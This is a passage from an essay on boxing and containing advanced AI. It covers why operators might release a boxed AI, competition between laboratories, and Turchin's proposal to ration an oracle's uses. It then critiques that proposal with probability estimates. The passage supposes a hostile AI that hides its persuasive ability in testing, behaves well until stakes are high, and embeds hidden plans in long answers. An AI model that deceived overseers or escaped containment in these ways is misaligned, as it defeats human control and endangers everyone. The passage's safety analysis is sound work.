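The desperate person's choice can be rational. Suppose a patient has a 1 per cent chance of surviving the year and thinks that a released AI would have a 10 per cent chance of saving them and a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. A patient who cared only about their own survival would release it, although everyone else would face a far worse bet and have no say in the decision.

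The fear of losing money only partly restrains companies. Sotala gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 because of a fault in its automated software, yet other firms continued to trust software with huge sums. He expects start-ups to be less careful than established companies, because they have less to lose and need some advantage to compete.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about these incentives, arguing that poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be good business and that a system would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusted it with important decisions. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that people have already given AI important work. The American armed forces use it widely, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic for unrestricted access to its leading model for all lawful purposes. Many people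 let AI answer their emails. Trials in less important work should catch a careless system, but not one that behaves well until the stakes are high enough.

The leading models of 2026 already work as agents, with access to company networks and permission to run programs, so boxing them would mean taking away access that customers pay for. The AI that a laboratory would most want to box is probably a new, unreleased model. Even then, the gatekeepers would be delaying a product that the owners had spent heavily to build.

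Competition between laboratories also removes much of the protection that careful committees provide. A laboratory may require all five of its gatekeepers to agree to a release, but it does not need the agreement of other laboratories. Suppose ten laboratories each have a boxed AI, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance per year of releasing it. The chance that at least one does so within five years is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. Better persuasion barely affects this figure if profit is the main reason for release. Turchin warns that boxing may even make matters worse, because it gives less careful projects an advantage over the laboratory that uses it.

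### A limited number of uses

If every box eventually fails, operators can still try to get what they need before it does. Turchin thinks containment should be seen this way. His model is the nuclear reactor, in which operators can control the chain reaction partly because some neutrons arrive late, giving them time to respond. His equivalent is a slow oracle, rather like a library, that helps people solve problems but can't quickly outsmart them.

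Containment can work only if the AI's ability stays below some threshold. Turchin suggests that an AI equal to about ten people working together would be useful and still controllable, while one equal to more than a thousand could break most defences. He calls the lower figure an intuitive bet, based on the number of people one manager usually supervises. How to apply that figure to current models is also unclear, because they can prove theorems that generations of mathematicians could not but are only somewhat more persuasive than a good debater. Containment depends more on an AI's persuasive ability than on its average ability across tasks, and an AI might hide some of its persuasive ability during testing.

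Below the threshold, Turchin would ration the number of uses. A self-driving car has to avoid a fatal mistake through billions of decisions, but people might need only a thousand answers from an oracle to solve their most important problems. If each answer carries a 1-in-10,000 risk of disaster, the chance of getting through all of them safely is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905,

or about 90 per cent. The operators therefore don't need perfect safety, as long as they stop in time.

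The formula treats disasters as independent accidents, but a hostile AI's attempts to escape would not be independent. This alone doesn't invalidate the result, because the chance that at least one of 1,000 uses ends in disaster can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, however closely the failures are connected. If each use really carried a risk of only 1 in 10,000, that sum would be 10 per cent, and the operators would have at least a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster against any opponent.

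Nobody could know that the risk was so low. Even if errors were purely random, operators would need about 30,000 uses without a disaster to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was no more than 1 in 10,000. That is thirty times as many uses as Turchin's plan allows, and each would carry the risk they were trying to measure. A hostile AI might give even 30,000 good answers only because it had not yet seen a good opportunity to cause a disaster.

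The table compares Turchin's random errors with a patient adversary. It assumes that there is a 10 per cent chance the AI is hostile and would succeed at its first good opportunity, and that one question in 50 provides such an opportunity.

| Number of uses | Risk from random errors | Risk from a patient adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 10% |

The risks from random errors and from the adversary are almost equal after 1,000 uses. Cutting the number of uses to 100 removes about nine-tenths of the first risk but only about an eighth of the second. A better persuader would find opportunities in more questions. If every question provided one, the risk would be 10 per cent on the first use, and limiting further uses would not reduce it. Turchin accepts this for the extreme case, writing that an oracle with an IQ of 1,000 would be unsafe to run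 even once, whatever the question.

The number of uses also doesn't measure how much information each answer contains. To save uses, Turchin suggests asking the oracle to write a simpler program that searches for life-extending drugs, so that people need to run the oracle only once. But a program with 100 lines of 40 characters each contains about 32,000 bits, while 1,000 yes/no answers contain 1,000. A single use could therefore give the AI far more room for a hidden plan than a thousand short answers would. The m^n bound takes this into account, but for an answer as long as a program, it is too high to offer any protection.
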